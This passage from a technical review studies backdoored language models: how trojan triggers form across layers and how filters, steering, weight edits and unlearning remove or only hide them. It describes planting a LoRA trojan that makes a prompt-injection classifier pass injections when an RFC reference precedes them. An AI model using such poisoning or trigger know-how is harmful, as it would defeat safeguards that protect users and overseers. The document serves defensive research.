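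The researchers propose from this that the signal travels at right angles to the model's own direction for French. The evidence shows only that the probes missed the signal. The researchers computed the French direction from 30 translated sentence pairs, and they acknowledge that in layers 16 to 29 the pairs differ too much for their average to be a stable direction. In those layers, there is no well-defined French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to.

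If the signal uses directions that aren't used for French text, a filter in the middle layers could remove it while preserving the model's French. Nobody has tested this on Gaperon. Some trojans are easier to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes linear probes that detected a trojan triggered by the year in the prompt, even though the probes' training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

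*LLM Forensics* found that, on the same Gaperon triggers, features of the attention and MLP outputs could reveal a trigger without giving useful control over it, a gap between detection and control that also appeared in the sycophancy study. Features of the residual stream at the bottleneck gave the strongest control, which fits the argument that much of a signal bypasses any one component.

### Heads that the trigger borrows

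By the time a trigger's signal affects the output, it runs through parts that the model also uses for ordinary language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, measured this overlap in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which have one trigger for French and another for German.

To find the heads that matter to a trigger, the researchers ran each model on a fake Latin phrase and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from runs with the real trigger phrase. To find the heads that matter to a language, they ran the model without triggers on an English passage followed by a French continuation, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from passages entirely in French. In both cases they ranked the heads by how much more likely the replacement made the correct next token, and kept the top ten.

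Three to six heads appeared in both lists, depending on the model and language, compared with almost none expected by chance. The model uses many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. The most important shared head also gave similar outputs after a trigger and in natural text in the same language. The cosine similarity between the outputs, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.37 to 0.80 in every case except French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

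Lasnier and colleagues place trigger recognition much earlier, in the first 7.5–12.5% of the 8B model's depth and the first four to seven layers of the 24B model. The heads tied to the trigger are mostly in the upper third of the 8B model, including layers 27 and 30. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no component contributes much between layers 18 and 30. The two studies used different scores and comparison inputs, and one measured single heads while the other measured whole attention outputs.

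For German, blocking the shared heads made the model worse at predicting text after the trigger, but also worse at predicting ordinary German. For French, in the 8B and 24B models, it had almost no effect on either, so it would not have stopped the trojan. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

The same conflict would arise for a filter trained on clean text. If that text includes French, training favours preserving whatever those heads contribute. If the text is all English, the filter may weaken French in general, which would suppress this trojan but also remove a skill the owner probably wants. It is still unknown whether trojans with harmful followups reuse existing parts of the model in the same way.

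### A trojan planted through an adapter

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied a trojan in a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight updates that people share online. With the adapter, Qwen 2.5 1.5B classified prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip hidden instructions to a model. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to plant the trojan. When "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before the prompt, the model classified every injection in the test as harmless. References to other RFCs, which are internet standards documents, worked almost as well.

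To locate the trojan, Lelle ran a clean adapter and a poisoned one on the same 30 triggered injections. He copied outputs from the clean run into the poisoned run, four neighbouring layers at a time, at one of three weight matrices. In Qwen's MLP, two matrices expand the input and a third, the down-projection, shrinks the result and writes it to the stream:

**m(x) = W_down(φ(W_gate x) ∘ W_up x)**

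Here φ is a nonlinear function and ∘ multiplies two lists element by element. The table shows the share of injections that the trigger got past the classifier, which was 0.733 without any copying.

| Matrix whose output was copied | Lowest share | Layers copied | Average over 25 sets of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, value matrix | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0.605 |
| MLP, gate matrix | 0.100 | 17–20 | 0.371 |
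| MLP, down-projection | 0.033 | 18–21 | 0.276 |

Lelle concludes that the trojan runs through the MLPs in the middle and later layers, roughly 14 to 25 of 28, with the down-projection as the strongest single cause. The location is plausible, but the ranking of the matrices is less informative than it looks. The down-projection's output is the entire MLP output, so copying it also replaces anything the gate matrix contributed, whereas copying the value matrix's output replaces only one part of attention. Copying the whole attention output would be a fairer comparison, but Lelle did not test it. Copying just the value matrix's output still reduced the count from 22 of 30 injections to 14.

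The experiment copied late MLP outputs from the clean adapter into the poisoned one. The clean adapter was processing a real injection, so these outputs probably carried its correct verdict, and inserting them could fix the answer without changing the part of the model that recognises the trigger. The experiment also compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one.

*LoRAScan* (2026) examines the narrow middle of each low-rank update in the adapter. It reports that triggers cause brief bursts of activity there, which are easiest to detect at a few of the places where the adapter attaches. In LoRA, the matrix leading into this narrow middle is also called the "down-projection", but it is different from the MLP matrix of the same name.

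### Why the studies point to different layers

| Study | Model | How the trojan got in | Trigger and effect | Where it mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium, 355M | Fine-tuning of all weights | Three English words; toxic text | MLPs in layers 1–3 and 5 of 24 |
| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* | Gaperon-8B | Pre-training | Three Latin words; French | Heads in layers 3–7 and the MLP in layer 31, of 32 |
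| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon 1B, 8B and 24B | Pre-training | Three Latin words; French or German | Recognition in early layers; mostly later heads shared with ordinary language |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | LoRA adapter | A reference to a standard; the label "benign" | MLPs in about layers 14–25 of 28 |

The studies differ in trigger, model, planting method and measurement, so the table can't show which of these moves a trojan earlier or later. Model size alone is a poor explanation, because important early stages were found in models both smaller and larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, but not in Qwen.

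A likelier reason is that a trojan has at least two stages, recognising the trigger and producing the followup, and different methods are sensitive to different stages. The Gaperon studies found both. Lelle's copying would detect the second stage most easily, because the clean activations supply a different answer. Lamparth and Reuel found only an early stage, and two stages don't explain why none of GPT-2 Medium's later modules mattered. Several of those modules may each contribute to the followup, so that removing one makes little difference.

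### A filter before, during or after the signal forms

Before layer 3 of Gaperon-8B, the trigger is still nine separate word pieces, each at its own position. To block the trigger there, a filter that handles each position separately would have to distort those pieces enough to stop later attention heads from detecting the phrase. Ordinary text uses the same pieces, so a filter that preserves ordinary text well will tend to preserve the trigger too. A one-word trigger such as Hernandez's "Alpha" doesn't need to be assembled, because the embedding already identifies it.

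A filter on one attention output can stop very little of the signal while it is forming, because the ten strongest heads together supply at most a quarter of the effect. A filter on the residual stream after layer 4 would stop more, but heads in layers 5 to 7 could still add the rest from the other trigger positions. In GPT-2 Medium, where a few early MLPs matter more, blocking one of them halved the toxicity score.

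After the signal has formed, the stream is clearly a better place for a filter than single components, where there would be little of the signal to remove. In Gaperon-8B, the most promising range is between layer 17, after which the model no longer seems to need the trigger tokens, and the MLP in layer 31. In that range, the signal is complete, sits at one position and may still be distinct from ordinary French. After layer 31, it has become a preference for French words, and a filter could reduce it only by making French less likely in general.

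The adapter trojan needs a late filter for a different reason. If the MLPs in layers 14 to 25 write the wrong verdict, a filter at layer 10 has to remove whatever they respond to, while a filter after layer 25 can act on the verdict itself. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a defence against trojans in adapters, steers the residual stream in the last eight layers.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a signal that forms in the first quarter of the model would be complete after layer 2. Filters on the residual stream in the middle and late layers would all come after that point, so their depth should make little difference. That would fit the slight advantage Hernandez found for later layers. The very early filters were at a disadvantage both because they came before or during the signal's formation and because they acted only on attention. But if Hernandez's trojans form as late as Lelle's seems to, late filters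 should work clearly better than earlier ones, even when every filter acts on the residual stream.

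## Early, middle and late layers compared

Hernandez's second claim is that filters work best in the latest layers. This is plausible because a late filter catches everything the earlier blocks have written, leaves fewer blocks that could undo its change, and acts on a signal closer to a choice of words. Hernandez's experiment can't test these reasons separately, since it found only a slight advantage for later layers and had no early residual-stream filter. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from steering and fine-tuning.

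### What a late filter catches

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream is the sum of 7 terms after layer 2 and 25 terms after layer 11, the last layer. A filter after layer 2 does not directly change the 18 terms added later.

This count exaggerates the advantage of a late filter, because layers 3 to 11 compute those 18 terms from whatever the early filter lets through. If the early filter deletes the trojan's signal at every position, and nothing else in the stream can restore it, the later terms won't contain it either. A late filter catches more only when a later block recomputes the signal from something harmless that the early filter let through, such as the word "Alpha".

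Placing a filter later helps only up to the layer where the signal is complete. That was about layer 7 of 32 for the trojan in Gaperon-8B, but perhaps layer 25 of 28 for the adapter trojan in Qwen.

### What a late filter leaves running

A filter has no direct effect on the layers before it. With a filter after layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the attention heads in layers 0 to 9 still read unfiltered vectors at every position. If the trigger is in the prompt, these heads can detect it each time the model produces a new token, and the filter has to suppress the result each time. With a filter after layer 2, only the heads in layers 0 to 2 can read the unfiltered trigger.

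A filter after layer 11 can only change the scores for the next word. It might make "silence" less likely after "A great", but the model will already have detected the trigger and computed how to continue. That may be enough for an owner who only wants the followup to stop, but an early filter would be better for one who wants the model to compute as if it had never learned the trojan, provided the early filter suppresses the followup equally well.

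### What later blocks can undo

When a researcher ablates one layer of a language model, later layers can make up for some of the loss, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the Hydra effect. For example, if a layer adds 3 points to a word's score but setting the layer's output to zero lowers the score by only 1, later layers have supplied the other 2. Something similar can happen when the weights are changed. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) cites earlier work in which later computation often corrected small edits to early layers.

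Later blocks can compensate for a filter only by using information that still reaches them, and much more information gets past a filter on one attention output than past a filter on the whole residual stream. The risk that later blocks will undo the filter's effect without this being noticed is therefore greatest for a filter on a single component in an early layer. A filter after the last block carries no such risk because no blocks follow it.

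Models can also recover visibly in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 prompts asking for explanations of everyday and technical subjects. While a model answered, they added a direction for an unrelated topic to its residual stream at every new token. They took the directions from sparse autoencoders and adjusted each one's strength until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model then divided each answer into attempts, counting a new attempt only if the answer explicitly started over, and scored each one.

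In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave an explanation that scored 75. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. It started over and improved in 3.8% of all answers, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers included a restart.

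McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80. They suggest that an early intervention leaves more computation to process the disturbance and perhaps correct it, which would favour late filters. But they chose layer 33 after seeing that it gave clearer cases of recovery than layer 50, where their autoencoder had been trained. They also tried two layers in Gemma-2-27B and chose layer 22 over layer 34 because it produced more recoveries. Both choices fit the hypothesis, but neither was a planned test of it. The Gemma comparison also rests on few cases, because fewer than 50 of 4,914 answers recovered even at layer 22.

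The choice of layer also complicates the comparison between models. Llama-3.3-70B was steered 41% of the way through its layers and the smaller models between 48% and 62%, so some of the large model's resistance could come from the earlier intervention. Depth is unlikely to explain all of it, since Gemma-2-27B was steered at 48% and hardly recovered.

A further experiment suggests that a model's own off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, regardless of how many layers come after the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginnings of off-topic answers with the steering switched off. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when it was steered on the same prompts. Because the model processes the off-topic text through all of its layers, it could detect the problem even if the steering acted only near the last layer.

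The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. With the steering still on, the model's answers scored an average of 8.7 with no on-topic text to continue from, 30.4 with on-topic text supplied by the researchers, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. Later layers may be counteracting the steering, but the model's own correction may also be better text to continue from.

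Open recovery of this kind seems a smaller threat to a filter than silent repair, though nobody has tested this with a trojan. The steered models returned to the task in the prompt. When a filter has suppressed a followup, the preceding text is ordinary and gives the model no obvious reason to return to the followup.

### How close the signal is to a word

The logit lens is one way to measure how close an activation is to a choice of words. It applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream in a middle layer, skipping the remaining blocks. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used it on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, with five kinds of question with one-word answers, such as simple sums and the next item in a sequence.

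From layer 0 to layer 15, the correct answer never had the highest score. It emerged between layers 18 and 24. Yet at layer 5, a small trained network could already recover the next item in a sequence with 91% accuracy. The model had computed the answer by then, but in a form that its final scoring step could not use.

Billa then tried to steer the model from one answer to another, for example from "London" to "Paris". The steering vector was the average activation for prompts with the target answer minus the average for the other prompts. Steering at the middle layer did nothing, while steering at a late layer such as 22 worked. Steering success and the activations' closeness to words both increase with depth, so depth alone could explain the link between them. After Billa accounted for the layer number, the logit lens still predicted the effect of steering, with a correlation of 0.51 across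 the five kinds of question.

This is good evidence that a late layer is better for inserting a particular word, but weaker evidence about where to place a filter. A steering vector has to point towards the new word in a form that the rest of the model can use, whereas a filter only has to disrupt the trojan's signal. In Gaperon-8B, corrupting the signal in the middle layers stopped the switch to French, even though probes in those layers did not identify the signal as French.

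The change from an early form to a choice of words can also be sudden. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In several models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers were both low through most layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. That layer differed between models, so two filters at the same relative depth could act before the choice of words in one model and after it in another.

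Activations that are closer to words are not always better for steering. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies small models fine-tuned on documents about narrow subjects, such as baking cakes. It compares their activations with those of the original models at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the models' depth. The words that the researchers could read from the difference became more relevant to the subject with depth, especially at the last layer. But steering with the difference worked best at the middle layer and got worse in later layers. The fine-tuned models would write about their subject in many different words, whereas each of Billa's prompts called for a single word.

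### Scaling the dose to the stream

A comparison between layers is fair only if the intervention is equally strong at each one. This is difficult on the residual stream because its vectors generally get longer with depth. Suppose every attention and MLP output in GPT-2 small had the same length as the embedding, and all these vectors were at right angles to each other. The residual stream vector would then be the sum of 3 terms after layer 0 and 25 terms after layer 11, so it would be √(25/3), or about 2.9, times as long after layer 11.

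Activations grow less evenly in real models. *Selective Steering* (2026) measured their length in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that it grew quickly in the early layers, stayed fairly stable in the middle layers and rose steeply near the output.

A steering vector of length 20 is half as long as an early-layer stream vector of length 40, but only an eighth as long as a late-layer stream vector of length 160. Each block normalises the stream before using it, so its response to the steering vector depends mainly on this ratio. The same vector therefore has a weaker effect in late layers than in early ones.

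Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, expresses the dose at a layer as

**η = |α| m / r**

where α is the number that multiplies the steering vector, m is the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, and r is the average length of the stream without steering. If m is 10 and r is 40, setting α to 2 gives a dose of 0.5. If a later layer has an m of 20 and an r of 160, the same α gives a dose of 0.25. Comparing the two layers at α = 2 would make the later one look less effective than it is.

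In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a model that turns an image into a series of vectors and processes them alongside the text. They calculated steering vectors for 50 random pairs of image categories and added them at all the image positions. Steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. The effect of steering was greatest in early layers and weakened with depth. But they used vectors of the same length in every layer, so the steering was probably weaker relative to the activations in later layers, which could have affected this result.

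Rajaram and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the dose. They set the whole residual stream to zero at every image position, one layer at a time, and scored the coherence of the model's description. This severely reduced coherence in early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. They conclude that by then the text positions already hold the image information needed for the description. A coherent description can still be wrong, so the score doesn't prove that all the information has moved, but the sharp drop in the effect of zeroing is hard to explain any other way.

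The same may be true of a trigger near the start of a long prompt, so an edit to only the suspected trigger words would have to be made in an early layer.

Comparing filters across layers requires a different measure of strength from the one used for steering. The length of the activation vectors matters less for a linear filter, because the filter's effect, apart from its constant term, grows with the activations it receives. Filters of equal rank can still do very different amounts of damage in different layers. If clean activations are spread over more directions in one layer than in another, a filter of rank 300 discards more useful information there. Comparing filters that increase the model's error on ordinary text by the same amount is therefore better than matching them by rank.

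### Changing a disposition

A disposition is a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests or agreeing with the user, that affects many different replies. Researchers usually steer dispositions at a middle layer, which Billa calls the standard rule of thumb. In Billa's test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the middle layer worked for refusal, although it had failed for one-word answers in other models.

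Raj searched for the best layer in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, across seven behaviours including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Raj first tested each behaviour's steering vector at every layer with α set to −1 and 1, then tested nine layers around the best one with α between −2 and 2. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined gain from steering in both directions.

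Even a search like this can miss the best layer. Raj's search compared layers at equal values of α rather than equal doses, so differences in dose may have made some layers look better than others. Raj also measured the damage to the model's general abilities only after choosing the layer, so the search could have missed a later layer where the filter had a smaller effect on behaviour but did less damage.

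*Selective Steering* gives a possible reason why middle layers work well. It compares activations from harmful and harmless prompts along a direction that separates them. In the early layers the two groups overlap, so there is little difference to act on. In the middle layers they lie clearly on opposite sides of zero, and in the late layers they remain separate, but less strongly. A change in the middle layers also leaves the model enough later layers to put the new tendency into words that suit the reply.

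Fine-tuning gives a similar picture. Some models become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one experiment, researchers produced it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with 64 layers, by training a LoRA on a single block. They tried four blocks separately, with the following results:

| Block trained | Harmful answers | Multiplier needed to steer the original model |
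|---|---|---|
| 20 | Many, and many incoherent answers | 150 |
| 30 | A moderate number | 35 |
| 40 | Many | 20 |
| 50 | Almost none | No harmful effect found |

The last column comes from a second step, in which the researchers calculated the average change that each LoRA made to the activations and added a multiple of it to the original model. The multiplier fell from 150 to 20 with depth, but this doesn't show that later layers are easier to steer. The researchers suggest that the vector from the earlier block may have been very short compared with the activations, in which case a large multiplier would produce a change of ordinary size.

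The failure at block 50 is more informative because training could make the LoRA's update as large as needed. By that depth, a single block may have too little computation after it to change the character of a whole reply. These results cover only one model and four blocks, though, and the weaker result at block 30 shows that the effect doesn't vary smoothly with depth.

The best layer also depends on the disposition. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the effective layers vary so much between concepts that a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work well at another. The researchers calculated 500 difference vectors for each concept at each layer and measured how closely the vectors agreed in direction. Layers with close agreement were more likely to give strong steering. A model's owner could therefore use this measure to choose a layer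 without running the steering, but only with examples of the concept, which the owner doesn't have when a trojan is unknown.

### Adding a skill

In experiments that teach a model something new, the best depth varies by task. Nowak and colleagues tried a single adapter at each possible position in a frozen image model, training it for several tasks. The early positions were best for recognising the digits in house numbers and worst for counting objects in computer-generated scenes. Results for different tasks were only weakly correlated, so the best position for one task did not reliably predict the best position for another.

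In the same study, many of the best adapters took information about the image from a late layer and fed it into an earlier one, and the model then ran again from the start. This suggests that choosing between early and late layers is partly a tradeoff between having good information about the input and having enough layers left to act on it.

Sehanobish and Lovering studied placement at the level of individual weights. Each of their LoRA updates had two matrices. They froze the first and trained only a small selection of entries in the second. They chose these entries before training by running about 50 examples through the model and picking those with the largest or most consistent gradients. Between 70% and 98% of the chosen entries were in layers 0 to 4.

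The effect of the selection depended on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model correct answers to copy. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers and rewards the better ones. The table compares the selected entries with the same number of entries chosen at random from all layers. The supervised scores are averages over seven general tests, and the GRPO scores are for school mathematics.

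| Model | Training | Before training | Random entries | Selected entries | All LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervised | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 70.9% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 79.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 87.6% |

With supervised training, updating random entries worked almost as well as updating selected ones, but with GRPO, the models learned nearly nothing when random entries were updated. According to Sehanobish and Lovering, this is because supervised training pushes the weights in much the same direction at every step, so updating almost any set of entries makes progress. GRPO's pushes mostly cancel out from step to step, and only a few entries are pushed in a consistent direction.

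These results show that the selected entries are good, but not that early layers are better than late ones, because the experiment did not compare the selected entries with the best entries from the late layers alone. The method may also favour early layers because gradients can be larger there. The residual stream vector has a smaller norm in early layers, so a small change is a larger share of it, and more blocks respond to the change.

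Sehanobish and Lovering used the logit lens to compare each trained model with its original, layer by layer, and found that the early entries changed the predictions most in the later layers. Training had made small early changes that grew as they passed through the model. This is the opposite of the repair that protects a model from early damage. Apparently, a change can either grow or fade in the later blocks, and it is most likely to grow if training selected it for its effect on the output.

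The best layer varies between models as well as between tasks. Da Silva and colleagues tested two methods for giving a model a task, such as naming the opposite of a word, without showing it examples. Both methods take activations from a run that includes examples and insert them at one layer of a run that doesn't. The researchers searched every layer in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

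A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads. After a full search over layers, heads and strengths, this method reached 90% of the accuracy that five examples would have given in 52% of model-task combinations. The task vector method, which replaces the residual stream with a copy from a run with examples, reached that level in 35%. The best layers varied widely, and some models did not respond at any layer. A result from 12-layer GPT-2 small may therefore be a poor guide to the best layer in another model, even when expressed as a percentage of depth.

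### Which purposes suit a late layer

To block a particular output, it is reasonable to place the filter in a later layer, up to a point. A late filter on the residual stream catches the signal after it has fully formed and leaves few layers that could restore it. But once the signal has become a preference for certain words, the filter can stop it only by making those words less likely in ordinary text too. The best place is probably late but before the last few layers, and it will differ between trojans. The evidence for this comes mostly from how trojans and one-word answers form, because the only direct test of filters found a slight effect.

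The rule is probably wrong for changing a disposition. Researchers usually steer dispositions from the middle of the model, and in the single-block experiment the latest block tested had almost no effect. This could matter for trojans that make the model behave a certain way, such as writing insecure code, instead of outputting a fixed sentence. For adding a skill, depth alone predicts very little, so an owner has to search for a good position or spread several modules through the model, as LARA does.

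A researcher could separate the effects of depth and hook point in the original claim by training filters on the attention result z, the MLP output and the residual stream after the block in every layer of GPT-2 small, for a total of 36 locations. Each location would need several filters with different random starts, since part of a filter's effect may come from its start. The researcher would adjust the rank at each location until all the filters increased the error on ordinary text by the same small amount, and then measure how often the followup appears after its trigger.

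Comparing layers at the same hook point, and hook points within the same layer, would separate the effect of depth from that of location in the block. The most useful new results would come from residual-stream filters in layers 0 to 2, which Hernandez did not try. If these filters removed trojans as often as the late ones, the slight disadvantage of Hernandez's early filters would have come from filtering attention rather than from filtering early. If they failed, activation patching with the known triggers could show whether the signal had not yet formed at that depth or later blocks had rebuilt it.

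## Whether the behaviour is removed or only hidden

A filter doesn't change the model's own weights, so the layers before it can still detect the trigger and the layers after it can still turn the trojan's signal into the followup. Hernandez distinguishes removing a trojan from erasing it, and a filter can only remove it.

### Taking the filter out

Anyone who can run the model without the filter gets the trojaned model back exactly. Removing a filter on the residual stream means deleting one step from the program that runs the model. This matters if the owner publishes the weights or passes them to a customer, or if someone steals them. It doesn't help the attacker in Hernandez's threat model, who controls only the inputs. The filter could also be lost by accident, for example if a tool that converts models between file formats doesn't recognise the extra module and leaves it out.

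An attention filter is harder to remove once the owner has folded it into the attention part's last matrix. If that matrix is W and the filter is UD, the folded matrix is WUD. The directions the filter discards no longer have an effect, and nobody can work out from WUD alone what W did with them. But someone with an earlier copy of the model could restore W, and folding doesn't change the other layers.

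Later training could also restore the behaviour if the owner fine-tunes the model with the filter in place and the new data contains some triggered examples. The early layers still recognise the trigger, so training only has to get that information past the filter. It could move the signal into a direction that the filter lets through, or teach the later layers to read the scrambled signal. Without triggered examples, the training objective doesn't reward either change, although either might happen by chance.

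The nearest evidence concerns pruning, which deletes parts of a network that seem to serve the trojan. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests defended versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, by training them on 10 to 500 new poisoned samples. In pruned models, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour) was high again after as few as 50 samples. It rose much more slowly in models treated with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes directions from the weights.

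The paper takes this as a sign that pruning had only suppressed the trojan. But the comparison did not include a never-poisoned model, and Lelle planted a new trojan in a Qwen adapter with only 25 examples. A trojan that appears after 50 samples may therefore be a remnant of the old one or a new one.

### What a separate module is good for

Keeping the filter separate from the model also has advantages. A linear filter is one matrix and one constant vector, so the owner can list the directions it discards and see how it changes the model's activations on any text. The owner can also weaken the filter, or remove it the same day if it turns out to make the model worse at French.

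Running the model with and without the filter could help find the trojan. If the two versions usually agree but differ sharply on one prompt, that prompt is worth checking. Only the layers after the filter would have to run twice. However, a filter that degrades the model's output on ordinary text would cause many false alarms.

An owner who keeps the old weights can undo any weight edit and compare the two models, just as they could by removing a filter. The filter's advantage is instead that its change is in one place and has a form simple enough to study. This is also true of a LoRA update that has not been merged into the weights.

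### What an adequate test would measure

Hernandez's scores covered only the followups, and a filter that ruins all text gets a perfect score on that measure. This table illustrates the problem with invented figures. Filter A returns the same vector for every input, and Filter B is reasonable but imperfect. Both were trained on stories.

| Invented example | Followup after the trigger | Perplexity on stories | Perplexity on news | Multiple-choice accuracy (chance: 25%) |
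|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96% | 14 | 30 | 41% |
| Filter A | 0% | 2,400 | 5,100 | 25% |
| Filter B | 5% | 13 | 36 | 39% |
| LoRA trained on the same stories | 60% | 12 | 31 | 41% |

Filter A has the best result in the first column, but a model with this filter can no longer write or answer questions. Filter B does better than the original model on stories, because next-word training has tuned it to stories, and its damage appears only on news. The ordinary text used for testing should therefore include some that is unlike the training data.

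Measuring the trigger success rate takes many prompts. If none of 200 triggered prompts produces the followup, the true rate could still be 1.5%, since at that rate 200 independent trials would produce no followups about one time in twenty. A more sensitive measure is the probability that the model gives to the whole followup, compared with the probability in a model that never had the trojan. The followup may be too unlikely to appear in samples but still far more likely than in the model without the trojan. Repeating the test with noise added to the activations is also worthwhile, because in Hernandez's experiment this sometimes revealed followups that had seemed absent.

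A researcher should choose the filter's location and rank using some trojans and report its success on others. Hernandez looked for the locations with the lowest scores on the same five triggers, and the best of many locations will usually look better than it is. The triggers held back for reporting should differ in form as well as wording, and include both phrases and whole paragraphs.

To test persistence, the researcher would fine-tune the filtered model on increasing numbers of triggered examples and count how many it takes to bring the trojan back. A model that never had the trojan should go through the same training for comparison. If both models need about the same number of examples, the earlier trojan does not help the filtered model relearn the behaviour.

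The last requirement is a baseline that trains the same number of parameters on the same clean data. Without it, nobody can tell whether the bottleneck or the clean training removed the trojan. This baseline is easy to build for a rank-300 filter, because a rank-300 LoRA update to a 768 by 768 weight matrix has exactly as many weights as D and U together.

The effect of clean training alone varies widely. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned poisoned models on clean examples. In Mistral-7B, attack success for a one-word trigger fell from 90.2% to 1.6%, but for a trigger made of several lines of verse it stayed at 100%. In Llama-3-8B, average attack success over three triggers fell only from about 95% to 90%. Hernandez's triggers were also single words, so part of the filters' success could have come from training on clean stories rather than from the filters' low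 rank.

### Stopping the model from writing a direction

One method that changes the weights is closely related to the ideal filter. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assume that the model's owner has already found the trigger and knows where in the prompt it goes. At each layer, they average the residual stream over the model's responses to triggered prompts, and separately over its responses to ordinary ones. They take the difference between the two averages, remove the part along the ordinary average, and scale the result to length 1 to get the trojan direction b.

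They then edit every matrix W with which an attention or MLP part writes to the stream, an operation called weight orthogonalisation. In its plain form, it is

**W′ = W − bbᵀW**

After the edit, the module's output has no component along b for any input. The edit applies the projection I − bbᵀ to what each module adds to the stream, while a filter on the stream applies it to the running sum. The edit therefore doesn't remove anything that earlier, unedited layers wrote along b. However, it adds no computation at run time, and there is no separate module that someone could remove.

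The plain edit made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, because b overlapped with directions that the models use for refusing. Kim and colleagues therefore find four perpendicular refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and make the subtraction only along the part of b that is perpendicular to all four:

**u = (I − RRᵀ)b**

**W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²**

For example, suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), the trojan direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a module would write (1, 1). The plain edit changes this output to (0.16, −0.12), which has no component along b, but it also reduces the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. The second edit gives (1, −0.75), which keeps the refusal component at 1 and also has no component along b, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. However, it moves the output further from the original, by 1.75 compared with 1.4 for the plain edit.

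Kim and colleagues tested six trojans in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The planted behaviours were an insult, a refusal of harmless requests and a secret key inserted into program code, each with two triggers.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Loss of general ability | Change in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 99.50% | – | – |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 points |
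| | Weight orthogonalisation | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 points |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 99.08% | – | – |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 points |
| | Weight orthogonalisation | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 points |

A negative loss means that the model improved. The results for clean fine-tuning have a standard deviation of more than 40 points, so it must have worked well on some trojans and barely at all on others. The overall fall in harmful replies on Qwen is misleading because it comes from a single trojan, for which they fell by 28.5 points. For the other five, they rose by 1.2 points on average. The planted refusal was the hardest trojan to remove from Qwen because removing it conflicts with protecting the refusal directions. Attack success was still 11.5% and 15.5% for the two triggers.

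The edits to Gemma started at the twelfth of its 34 blocks. For one trojan, Kim and colleagues also tried editing all 34, which lowered attack success from 3% to zero but raised the loss of general ability from 0.21% to 4.05%. This supports leaving the early layers alone when the direction is known, although starting at the twelfth block still means editing two thirds of the model.

The paper does not test whether the trojan comes back after further fine-tuning, and leaves that to future work. The first eleven blocks are unchanged and may still recognise the trigger, so a weight edit can also stop a behaviour without erasing all of it.

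### Unlearning one trojan and losing others

Machine unlearning originally meant making a model forget particular training examples without retraining it from scratch. In 2024 it looked unreliable as a remedy for poisoned data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites work from that year by Pawelczyk and colleagues on the difficulties of unlearning when the model's owner doesn't know all the manipulated examples. In *Potion* (2024), Schoepf and Foster add that even retraining fails in that case, because the undetected poisoned examples reintroduce the trojan. *MUBox* (2025) reported that unlearning's success on image classifiers varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the owner knew which data was poisoned.

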